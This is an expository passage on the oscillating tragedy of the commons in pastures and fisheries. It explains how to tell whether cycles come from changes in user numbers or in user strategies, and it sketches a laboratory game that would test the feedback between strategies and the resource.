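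Timing alone doesn't show whether people changed their strategy or their numbers changed. In the basic pasture model, overuse peaks a quarter of a cycle after the grass does. In the classic predator–prey model, predators peak the same fraction of a cycle after their prey when the swings are small. A fishing fleet that grows and shrinks with profits behaves much like a population of predators.

Data on individual users make it easy to separate changes in the number of users from changes in their average effort, because total effort is the product of the two. If a fleet's total effort doubles while the number of boats rises from 100 to 190, the average boat is working only about 5% harder, so new arrivals explain nearly all of the increase. Even a large change in average effort could come from careful crews leaving and careless ones staying, so researchers would need to follow the same crews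 over time to see whether their behavior changed.

They would also need to compare what restrained and unrestrained users earn at the same time, once when the resource is rich and again when it is poor. If heavy users always earn more, the oscillating tragedy can't explain the cycle. If the advantage reverses, they would next need to find out whether people copy successful neighbours or plan ahead. In a fishery, the timing of entry is a clue. Owners who respond only to current profits enter when the stock is above its equilibrium, but owners who expect a recovery may enter well before that if the fleet is small.

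A laboratory game could test the whole feedback loop between players' strategies and the resource. The stock would regrow, and effort would cost enough that heavy harvesting loses money when the stock is low. Players would see what others earn and wouldn't know when the game would end. In theory, swings die out in the simplest fishery, so the game would also have to make each method more productive as more players use it. In a second version, a computer would hold the stock constant however much the players harvested. If their strategies kept swinging there too, the resource couldn't be causing the cycle.
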